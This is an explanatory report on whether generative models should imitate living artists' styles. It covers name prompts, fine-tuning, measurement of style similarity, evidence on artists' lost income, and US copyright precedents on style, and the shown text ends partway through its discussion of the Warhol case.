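# Should Generative Models Honor Requests to Imitate a Living Artist's Style?

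## What is being asked when a prompt names a living artist?

Generative models are programs that produce pictures, music or text from a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts contain an artist's name, because a name is the shortest way to ask for a particular look or sound. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found that 14.7% of a random sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney named one artist and another 10.8% named several. A name prompt uses an artist's name to request that artist's style, meaning the recurring features by which people recognize the artist's work, apart from the content of any single work. Many of the artists named are alive and still sell work in that style. These artists, the users and the companies that build the models disagree about whether a model should comply.

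### Two early cases

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. In August 2022 the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run for free. By mid-September a website that tracked over 10 million of its images and prompts showed Rutkowski's name in about 93,000 prompts, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), an article in MIT Technology Review. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. A user could describe a wizard fighting a dragon, add "Greg Rutkowski" at the end, and get an image fairly close to his style. Rutkowski thought at first that this might bring him new audiences. Then he searched for his name to see whether a piece he had worked on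 was out, and found pictures that carried his name but that he had not made.

How often the name appeared depends on whose prompts one counts. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found it in 41.06% of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, started from about 1.5 million prompts and found it in 9.58% of those that named anyone, and so in a smaller share of all the prompts. The samples evidently came from different groups of users, so neither figure is a rate for all users. Nine of the ten most-named artists on McCormack and colleagues' list were living, nearly all of them illustrators in their thirties and forties. Requests later spread over many more names. The top artist's share of mentions in the study's Midjourney prompts fell from 4.10% in 2022 to 0.51% in late 2023, when the top artist was the film director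 Wes Anderson.

Imitating Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, involved the extra step of adapting a model to her work. In the fall of 2022, Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada, announced on Reddit a version of Stable Diffusion that he had adapted to her style using 32 of her illustrations. Baio (2022) interviewed them both for *Invasive Diffusion*. Kalu hoped to make comic books and had not known Mengert's work until he helped another user who was trying to imitate it. Adapting the model took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. Mengert called the result "invasive" and said she would have refused if he had asked. She also could not have agreed on her own, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House own some of the 32 pictures.

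The use of her name bothered Hollie Mengert most. She did not see her own decisions in the characters that the model drew, "and yet my name is still part of the tool." Kalu had meant the name partly as credit, because he did not want to train on a single artist and hide the influence. Her reaction suggests that an artist can want less credit when it is given without her consent. After Baio told him how she felt, Kalu gave the model a generic title and added a note that she had no connection with it. The note appears on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, just below the instruction to type "holliemengert artstyle".

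### Five different requests

People put names in prompts for different reasons, and an objection to one kind of request often has no force against another.

A user who types "Greg Rutkowski's *Castle Defense*, exactly as he painted it" wants a copy of an existing work, which is the kind of request copyright covers most directly. Copyright is the exclusive right, for a limited term, to copy, adapt and distribute an original work. Anyone else needs a license (the owner's permission, usually for a fee) unless an exception applies. The main American exception is fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The dispute here is about how much of the painting reappears in the generated image.

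The prompt "Garfield asleep on a bookshelf" is a request for a character. The image need not reproduce any particular drawing, but copyright can cover a character as well as the drawings of it. The copyright owner is usually a company, so the artist who drew the character may have no say in its use.

The prompt "A castle at dusk, anime" names a genre. Thousands of people work in it, and none of them could grant or withhold permission for the rest. This is probably the least troubling of the five requests, and it is very common. McCormack and colleagues found "anime", "fantasy" and "manga" among the popular style terms. They also found "Pixar", which is harder to classify because many employees share the look it names and one company sells it.

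Someone who types "A castle at dusk by Greg Rutkowski" is asking for one artist's style. The castle is new, and perhaps no brushstroke in it matches anything he has painted. Stew (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports Rutkowski saying that the software had not pasted in bits of his work and was "more like it's following some movements similar to my works." Copyright mostly doesn't protect style, so much of the argument is about fairness. Kapwing's *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images* presents two views. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that artists have always borrowed techniques from earlier work, and that copyright does not protect the ideas behind an image. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, counter that some styles are so distinctive that they become nearly synonymous with a person. Both points seem right, and they are compatible,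 because Appiah's is about what artists may learn from each other, while Riemer and Peter's is about what happens when a machine supplies one person's style to anyone who types the name.

A user who requests "a country ballad sung by Jason Isbell" is asking for the artist's voice, as another user might ask for his face. Isbell could still object if the song were entirely original, because the complaint is about the use of his voice. The relevant law is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or identity. In the United States, it is mostly state law.

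A prompt can turn from one kind of request into another without the user intending it. Byteside's *In the style of* describes asking Midjourney for a money tree in the style of Monet and getting an image with what looked like an attempt at his signature in the corner. The problem is worse in music, because a singer's style and voice are hard to separate. In August 2026, Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other musicians sued Suno, a company whose model generates songs. According to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026), their complaint says that Isbell's name produced an Americana song, "Paper Bell", with clear male vocals and a country twang like his. The name therefore produced a genre, a style and arguably a voice. Suno says its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics, as Houghton reports in *16 Artists Join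 Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026). If so, a user who asks for a style gets a genre. The plaintiffs allege that Suno's newest model still responds to their names, producing accordion-led folk-punk for Franz Nicolay, for example.

Litigants also dispute these categories, and a developer has every reason to describe as style what an owner describes as copied works. EVOX Productions, which owns a large library of car photographs, is suing Stability AI and others over about 104,000 of them. Three of the defendants argued in October 2026 that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

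### How a name calls up a style

Image generators are trained on pictures and the words that appear near them online, such as captions and tags. Stable Diffusion connects the two using a second model, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with their descriptions. CLIP converts text and images into lists of numbers, and its training made these lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. Because an artist's name appears beside that artist's pictures, it becomes associated with the features those pictures share. *Name Your Style* (2022) tested this by scoring artists' names against paintings, and the scores were markedly higher when the named artist had made the painting.

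The generator then starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided at each step by the numbers for the prompt. The word "dragon" steers the image toward wings and scales, while "Rutkowski" steers it toward whatever his pictures have in common. The two influences are partly separable inside the model. *StyleProtect* (2025) measured the layers that link words to parts of the picture and found that the middle ones respond more strongly to style words than to content words.

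This helps explain why more prompts named Rutkowski than Picasso. Rutkowski is prolific and posted many good-quality images on the portfolio site ArtStation. He also wrote English alt text for them, which screen readers read aloud to people with impaired vision, and this gave the training process unusually clean pairs of text and images. An earlier generator had also offered his name as a sample prompt, which must have helped.

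How much an artist's name changes the output depends on the prompt and the model. Su and colleagues generated pictures with and without an artist's name, keeping everything else the same, and scored their similarity. With the model SDXL, the average similarity was 0.571 for short prompts and 0.738 for long ones, so the name changed the picture less when the user had specified more. In two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, names often had little or no effect, possibly because the developers had filtered the training data. Su and colleagues add that such models may still reproduce a style if the user describes it in words, so removing the name does not necessarily remove the style.

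Models for other media work similarly. A music model associates words with instruments, rhythm and vocal tone. By predicting the next word, a language model learns a given writer's vocabulary and sentence rhythms, along with what critics and parodists have written about that writer.

Naming an artist in a prompt works best for artists with a large presence online. Fine-tuning removes that limit by further training an existing model on a small set of works, often one artist's, so that the model associates a chosen label with what those works share. In August 2022 Google announced DreamBooth, a method that needed only three to five images, but withheld the code because of possible misuse. Eleven days later an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a working version for Stable Diffusion. Baio tried it on 30 photographs of himself, which took about 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents.

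Fine-tuning also lets people outside the company that built the model decide whether to offer an artist's style. Kalu, not Stability AI, chose to offer Mengert's. Rutkowski later faced the same problem when a user made a new model of his style after his removal from Stable Diffusion. Futurism judged that artists would find it almost impossible to stop people from adapting open models this way.

Artists differ on how much of their style comes through in the imitations. Mengert thought the software caught brush texture, color and some shapes, which she called the most superficial layer of her art, but missed the relatable characters that get her hired. Rutkowski has said that even he would struggle to tell the imitations from his own work. In *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), living artists graded imitations of their own pictures and found Google's Gemini closer to their style than ChatGPT,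 though most would not call the results artworks. Since style is whatever lets people recognize the artist, a surface likeness may matter to buyers even when it disappoints the artist.

### Who has a stake, and why it matters that the artist is alive

Many artists do not object to the technology itself. The three who brought the first class action against image generators in January 2023 said they were not inherently opposed to AI but did not want it to exploit them (Fortune, 2023). Most users, like Kalu, have a project in mind and mean no harm, and Rutkowski says he does not blame those who type his name. Developers such as Stability AI maintain that their models create "entirely new and unique images."

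Companies that own rights have their own interests, which do not always match the artists'. Disney owns pictures that Mengert drew. Suno has licenses from Warner Music Group and others, but the musicians suing it argue that a label's license for recordings does not cover a performer's identity. These companies are also not simply opponents of AI. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney, which film studios are suing, has demanded that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros disclose their own use of AI. Audiences have a stake too, because they want to know whether the work they find is by the artist they were looking for.

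Besides complying, a developer can respond to a name prompt in three ways. It can refuse the request, through the model or its filters. It can let artists choose, either by allowing the use until an artist objects (opt-out) or by barring it until an artist agrees (opt-in). Or it can pay them. The last two respond to a complaint quoted in The Art Newspaper (2024) that companies train on artists' images "without consent, credit or compensation." The courts will not settle the matter soon. In the 2023 class action, the hearing on whether the case can proceed for artists as a group and whether either side can win without a trial is now set for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

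Some of an artist's claims survive death. Copyright usually lasts for decades afterward, and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore have joined the suit against Suno. But living artists have more to lose because imitations can take commissions from them. Rutkowski and Mengert compete for work with whatever the models produce under their names, while Picasso no longer has commissions to lose.

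A living artist can also say yes or no to being imitated, and Mengert said no. For *AI-Experiment* (2026), researchers worked with a painter, trained or fine-tuned a model on the painter's work, and had the painter reproduce the generated images on canvas. This is technically close to what Kalu did, but it is hard to see who could object to it.

The third difference is that people can more easily mistake an imitation of a living artist's work for the real thing. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) warns that imitators can take the commercial value of a style and also misrepresent the artist behind it. Rutkowski raised the second concern early, saying in the BBC's *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso* that results which carried his name but were not his would confuse people just discovering him. Scholars have catalogued most of what Monet painted,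 so people would be suspicious of a new "Monet". But Rutkowski is still adding to his work, so a stranger who sees an unfamiliar dragon with his name attached has no particular reason to doubt it.

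## How closely can models imitate an artist, and does it cost the artist work?

An imitation takes work from an artist only if a buyer accepts it in place of the artist's own. That depends partly on how closely it matches the artist's style, which is hard to measure because the available methods can disagree about the same picture. The effect on the artist's income is even harder to measure. Economists have good evidence that generative AI has hurt some artists, but they studied the arrival of AI work in general, not imitations of a particular artist's style.

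### How researchers measure style

One way to measure imitation is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on pictures by known artists, then test whether it can guess which artist was named in the prompt for a generated picture. Su and colleagues built a large test of this kind with images from Midjourney and three open models. They point out that a style becomes harder to see when the prompt asks for something outside the artist's usual subjects, such as "a village carved into a red canyon rock wall". So a classifier can fail because of the prompt, even if the model can imitate the style well. When the classifier chooses from a fixed list of names, a correct guess shows only that the picture looks more like that artist's work than the others'. If one artist on the list paints most of the dragons, the classifier may match a generated dragon to that artist by subject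 alone, regardless of style.

Distance scores compare the lists of numbers that a neural network such as CLIP produces for two pictures. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a popular network for this, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), trained on about half a million images tagged by artist, medium and movement so that its numbers would reflect style more than subject. The paper used CSD to analyze imitations of many artists, including Greg Rutkowski, and assumed that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 means it is present.

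That reading assumes that an artist's works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) checked this for 89 artists whose works are in the public domain, taking the median similarity between pairs of each artist's own works and subtracting the median similarity to the works of the closest other artist. For the Japanese artist Kawanabe Kyōsai, the medians were 0.449 and 0.534, a difference of −0.085. By this measure, Kyōsai's works are closer to Tōshūsai Sharaku's than to each other, so a high "Kyōsai" score might reflect only a general likeness to Japanese prints.

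The difference was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. The choice of statistic changes which artists fall below zero, so the overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one artist. The problem also appears in generated images. The intended artist got the highest score on 88 of 95 images for four artists with a positive difference, but on 1 of 92 for four with a negative difference.

The rate also tends to rise as a collection grows, because each added artist may turn out to be a closer match. It was 39.4% in one collection of 1,639 artists. Living fantasy illustrators share subjects, software and often clients, so their styles are probably at least as close to one another as the historical painters' were. A high score may therefore identify the wrong artist, and a low score doesn't rule out imitation.

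A model can also get some parts of a style right and others wrong. *Back to Back with a Copy* scored imitations with five networks and found that closeness in texture and color was only weakly related to closeness in composition (a correlation of 0.293, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together). Gemini's imitations were 15.2% closer than ChatGPT's in meaning but slightly further off in texture and color. Neither model reproduced the satire in Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers*, which depicts communist youth as rebels and villains to mock the Romanian propaganda of the 1980s. Both drew ordinary patriotic drummers, an error that distance scores have no obvious way to measure.

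The twelve artists in that project rated how well they recognized their own style in Gemini's imitations, giving an average of 4.99 out of 10. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) covers the earlier round, in which ChatGPT's imitations averaged 3.58. These middling scores come from a small group, most of them from the same gallery, who knew that a machine had made the pictures and may have marked them down for that. The researchers also uploaded the artists' works instead of typing their names, which gives a model much more information about the style.

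In a blind comparison, the judges don't know who or what made each work, so prejudice against machines cannot affect the result. But real buyers often know, and many care. The result also depends heavily on who the judges are, as the best experiment on prose shows.

### Early results for images

The first measurements used versions of Stable Diffusion that are now several years old. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) compared the model's output for "Artwork from" each of 70 artists with the top image-search hit for each artist. For 63 of the 70, the real picture was significantly closer to the model's imitations of that artist than to its imitations of the others. The test was somewhat lenient, since about 16 artists still passed when the researchers shuffled the real pictures among the artists at random, but 63 is well above that number.

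Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, define the imitation threshold as the number of an artist's pictures a model must be trained on before it can imitate that artist. Measuring it directly would require training a series of models on different numbers of pictures by the same artist, at an estimated cost of $10 million. They instead used the fact that some artists already appear in the training data far more often than others.

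"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" examined 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, mostly identified by an artist's name, and estimated how many images of each were in Stable Diffusion's training data. For each style, it generated 1,000 pictures with prompts such as "A painting in the style of X" and used CSD, a model that measures style similarity, to score them against the training images. It then sorted the styles by number of training images and looked for the point where the scores jumped. The jump came at 112 images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones in versions 1.1 and 1.5 of the model, and at 185 and 241 in version 2.1. The paper's headline range of 200 to 600 also covers faces, which needed more images. An art expert who rated pictures in 20 of the styles agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases.

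The method treats every picture by an artist as equally useful for learning, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Counting pictures by the artist's name can also miss some. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have only 19 images in the data, yet the model imitated him well, apparently because another 15,850 were labeled just "Mossa". Frochte's objection also applies because the scores come from CSD, so some of the jump may mark the point where the model has learned an artist's tradition.

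The threshold also applies only to a model's original training. Fine-tuning needs far fewer pictures, and 32 were enough to imitate Hollie Mengert. An artist with 50 pictures online might be fairly safe from prompts that use their name but still be easy to imitate through fine-tuning.

In music, a user may not need to name an artist to get an imitation. *The Artist is Present* (2025) reports that combinations of descriptive tags reliably steered music generators toward the sound of particular artists. The outputs were close to those artists' work but were not verbatim copies.

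### The experiment with 50 authors

The most informative test of imitation so far is about prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of the authors. The writers had no time limit and received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of excerpts, each with one written by a human and one by an AI.

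Readers then judged the pairs blind. They saw the author's original passage when choosing which excerpt better captured its style, but only the pair when judging quality. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

For the second half of the experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors, all living. They bought the books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained each model to turn these descriptions back into its author's prose. They excluded the test passages from training and checked that the models were not reproducing text from the books.

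They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, a higher ratio means they preferred the AI excerpts, and a lower one means they preferred the human ones.

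| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompting alone | Odds ratio, after fine-tuning | Predicted share choosing the AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 74% for the AI, not the 89% (eight wins in nine) it might suggest. Every win for the AI is also a loss for the human, and the ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's. At 74%, the AI's odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the human's are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives roughly 8.1. By the same arithmetic, the ratio of 0.16 for prompting alone means that experts chose the AI's version about 29% of the time. The change from 29% to 74% is still a striking reversal.

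Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features that mark prose as AI-written, such as clichés. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers had not minded these features much. They preferred the quality of the AI's writing even when the model was only prompted, and rated its style about equal to the humans'.

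The result held for nearly every author. With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won more than half of its comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. Its median win rate was 83% on style and 67% on quality. The advantage was statistically clear for 26 authors on style and 21 on quality. How much an author had published made almost no difference, so having a small body of work did not protect an author from imitation.

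Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to shape into a book.

Readers can judge voice and sentence rhythm from a 450-word excerpt, but not whether a plot holds together or a character stays interesting for 300 pages. The evidence on each author is also thin, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones. More important for the question of lost work, readers compared the Atwood imitation with other people's imitations, not with Atwood's own writing. The experiment shows that a cheap model can beat skilled imitators over a page or so, but not that Atwood's readers would choose the imitation over her next novel.

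The models date from 2024, so the poor results for prompting alone are weak evidence of what prompting can do now. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

All the judgments in the main experiment were blind, and they might change if the work were labeled as AI-generated. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that people are less willing to pay for AI-generated music. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that disclosure could weaken the preference they found, but suspect that many buyers would still choose AI-generated work if the price were low enough.

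### What has happened to artists' earnings

Economists mostly use a method called difference-in-differences to find out whether AI has reduced artists' income. They compare how a group that AI affects heavily and a similar group that it affects less changed after a new model came out. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of AI.

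The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied how generative AI affected freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT got about 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, and that the effects on image work were the same size after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. An early version of the study found larger losses for designers, image editors and artists, with 3.7% fewer jobs and 9.4% less income, according to COBS Insights' *AI tools cause a decline in freelancer work and income* (2023). The evidence that freelancers lost work seems solid, but the size of the loss is less certain. The data end six to eight months after the models' release, when the losses were still growing.

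Freelancers with the best records lost more than the others, though one might expect a good reputation to protect them. Consistent with this, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, price became a better predictor of whom Upwork clients wanted in the more exposed categories, and the worker's background became a worse one. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports on another analysis of freelance work, which found that postings for graphic designers and 3D modelers fell by 17% relative to manual-intensive jobs after the image generators came out.

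The most detailed evidence on illustrators comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime- and manga-style work and sell subscriptions and commissions. In October 2022 a company released NovelAI, an image generator unusually good at this kind of art. Within about a month, 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv were AI-generated. The share was only 4% for comics, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used the comic artists as a comparison group and found that illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they otherwise would have. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to commercial sites such as paid subscription pages.

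Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, and artists on Pixiv depend on attention to gain paying subscribers. The losses were larger for artists who drew mainly from franchises where AI users posted heavily, such as Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators responded by drawing from more franchises and avoiding the tags that AI posts used most. Uploads don't measure income, but artists who sell through the site probably lost some money when they posted less and drew less attention.

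A fall in uploads can have other causes, though. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that after DeviantArt introduced an image generator, digital artists on the site published 21% fewer works relative to makers of jewelry, dolls and other crafts. But DeviantArt also made artists' works available for AI training by default at the same time, so some artists may have uploaded less to keep their pictures from being used for training.

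*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a stock image marketplace that began allowing AI images in December 2022, but only in some categories. In those categories, total sales rose by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell substantially and about 23% of the artists who made them left the marketplace. In niche subjects, AI images almost entirely replaced the others. The platform sets one price for all images, so artists who stayed could not compete by charging less.

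Cheaper production can also enlarge a market enough to help the people already in it. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined an online platform after someone leaked an advanced image generator. Average prices fell, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue, and established creators kept most of it. These creators presumably used the tool themselves, whereas fewer than 0.5% of established artists on Pixiv did.

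Broader American data show less damage. Christos Makridis compared artistic occupations with more and less exposure to language models and found no clear collapse in earnings, according to the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*. Employment results were mixed, and the clearest changes were in working hours. But an index of exposure to language models may miss much of how image generators affect illustrators, and averages for a whole occupation can hide losses among freelancers.

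Artists' own accounts are bleaker. In a Society of Authors survey from early 2024, 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to AI and 37% reported lower income, according to CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse*. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, and some may have blamed AI for losses that had other causes.

Music is different again, because AI songs are plentiful but few people listen to them. The Next Web (2026) reports that by July 2026, about 90,000 AI-generated tracks were uploaded to the streaming service Deezer each day, more than half of all uploads. They drew only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, typically because someone had used bots to play the songs. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, found that 93% of AI music on Spotify gets few plays or none.

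Even songs that nobody hears can cost musicians money. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all streams. If AI tracks took 2% of the streams on such a service, 2% of the royalty pool would go to their uploaders, and everyone else would share the rest. Deezer says it withholds payment for fraudulent streams. Campaigners cite a much larger figure, nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud* attributes it to a forecast by the authors' rights organization CISAC and a consulting firm.

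### Does the artist's name make the loss worse?

These income studies measure what happens when AI makes illustrations, stock photos or songs abundant. An illustrator could lose work this way even if no user had ever heard of her. None of the studies compares artists whose names people type into prompts with similar artists whose names people don't use.

A developer that blocks Rutkowski's name might help him if a game studio wants his style in particular and uses the model to avoid paying him. But the block will not bring back commissions if the studio has stopped hiring fantasy painters because any competent picture of a dragon meets its needs.

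The Pixiv result comes closest to separating the two, because artists lost more where AI pictures competed with them directly. But that competition was over franchises such as Pokémon, rather than any one illustrator's style. The experiment with 50 authors did test imitations of particular people, and found them good enough to be plausible substitutes, but it involved no actual purchases.

A direct test would compare the commissions of artists often named in prompts with those of similar artists who are rarely named, from before image generators appeared until some years after. But the records are mostly private, and artists seldom learn about jobs they were never offered. Prompts have also spread over many more names since 2022, which would make the effect on any one artist smaller and harder to detect. The missing evidence is therefore a poor reason to conclude either that the harm is zero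 or that name prompts caused the measured losses.

### Who gains from imitation

The benefit to users is better documented. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that people preferred images whose prompts included an artist's name and thought them more attractive. It also used conjoint analysis, a survey method that infers the value of each feature from people's choices between products, and found that artists' styles raised the amount people would pay. Artists don't lose an equal amount, since many people who type a name would never have commissioned a painting.

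Developers and buyers of stock images gain as well. When OpenAI added a new image feature to ChatGPT in March 2025, pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli spread quickly across social media. Kim and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour. Goldberg and Lam estimate that the variety of stock images available to buyers rose by 28% to 35%.

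The evidence that imitation benefits the artists being imitated is mostly anecdotal. Rutkowski's early hope that the prompts would bring him new audiences is plausible, but no one seems to have measured whether such exposure leads to paid work. The clearest gains come when the artist takes part. A stroke had left the country singer Randy Travis unable to sing, but *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he put out new music again, after more than ten years without any, by using AI-generated vocals.

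## Does copyright protect a style?

American copyright law mostly does not protect style. An illustrator who loses commissions to pictures in her style usually has no copyright claim against the person who prompted a model with her name, however close the resemblance. But style still matters in two kinds of lawsuit. When an artist alleges that a picture copies one of her works, a shared style can support her claim. And when she sues a developer for copying her work to train a model, some judges and officials would count the harm from imitations against the developer, even if every imitation is lawful.

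### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The Supreme Court set out this distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had written a book explaining a bookkeeping system, with blank forms for using it, and a competitor sold forms that applied much the same system. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system. Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which excludes ideas, methods, concepts and principles from protection.

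It is often hard to tell where an idea ends and its expression begins. *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930) concerned a play and a film that both featured feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children marry. Judge Learned Hand observed that one can describe any plot in more and more general terms until little remains except its theme. At some point the description becomes too general to cover anything the author owns, and Hand doubted that anyone could ever fix that point.

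With pictures, too, copyright protects expression but not ideas. The exact placement of the dragon, rider and tower in a Rutkowski painting is expression. A tiny rider facing a huge dragon is an idea, and misty fantasy scenes with dramatic light are more general still. An artist's style is usually closer to these general ideas than to expression. Copyright also applies to individual works, while a style only shows up across several.

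The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) gives three reasons for not protecting style. Protection would conflict with section 102(b). The elements of a style are usually hard to define separately from a particular work. Later artists also need to build on those elements, as Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had both argued. But the Office added that if a user asks for a picture "in the style of" an artist and the model reproduces protected parts of a particular work, the artist can still sue over that work.

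### How much can a shared style prove?

*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) is probably the most helpful precedent for artists. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a New Yorker cover that shows the world as a self-absorbed Manhattanite might see it, with a few detailed city blocks in the foreground and everything beyond the Hudson River reduced to a few marks. Columbia later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that looks east instead, over similar blocks and across the Atlantic to Moscow. Columbia's art director admitted using Steinberg's picture as a reference, but the company argued that it had taken only the idea of a New Yorker's distorted map.

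Judge Louis Stanton agreed that anyone could use the idea, but he ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He noted the sketchy, whimsical style of both pictures and wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression.'" He also found many similarities beyond style. Both pictures look down a wide cross street toward a river, draw individual buildings similarly, use childlike lettering and mark the sky with a band of blue. The shared style strengthened a case that already rested on a particular drawing. If Columbia had commissioned a view of a Moscow courtyard in Steinberg's style, with none of those details, Steinberg would probably have lost.

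A later music case seemed to go further. In 2015 a jury found that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Gaye's family ended up with about $5.3 million and half of the song's future publishing income. Their expert had described a collection of smaller similarities, including some in the hooks, bass lines and keyboard parts, rather than one long copied melody. In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, objecting that the Gayes had managed to copyright a musical style.

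The majority denied this and relied heavily on procedure. Appeals judges defer to juries, and the songwriters' lawyers had not asked for judgment as a matter of law at the right point in the trial. The ruling therefore settled less about style than people often assume. Songwriters may still worry that using a familiar groove could get them sued.

The cases against Ed Sheeran had the opposite outcome. Owners of shares in Gaye's "Let's Get It On" argued that Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" used a similar four-chord progression with the same syncopated rhythm. A jury cleared him in May 2023. Later that month Stanton, who had ruled for Steinberg 36 years earlier, dismissed a second suit, and the appeals court in New York affirmed the dismissal in *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024). The court accepted that copyright can sometimes protect a selection of common elements, but not this pairing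 of chords and rhythm, because many songwriters had used it and protecting it would have denied everyone else a basic tool.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned the use of a specific photograph, not the copying of a style. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Warhol based a series of silkscreen portraits on her photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the foundation that owns Warhol's copyrights licensed one of the portraits to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had made fair use of the photograph by giving it a new meaning.

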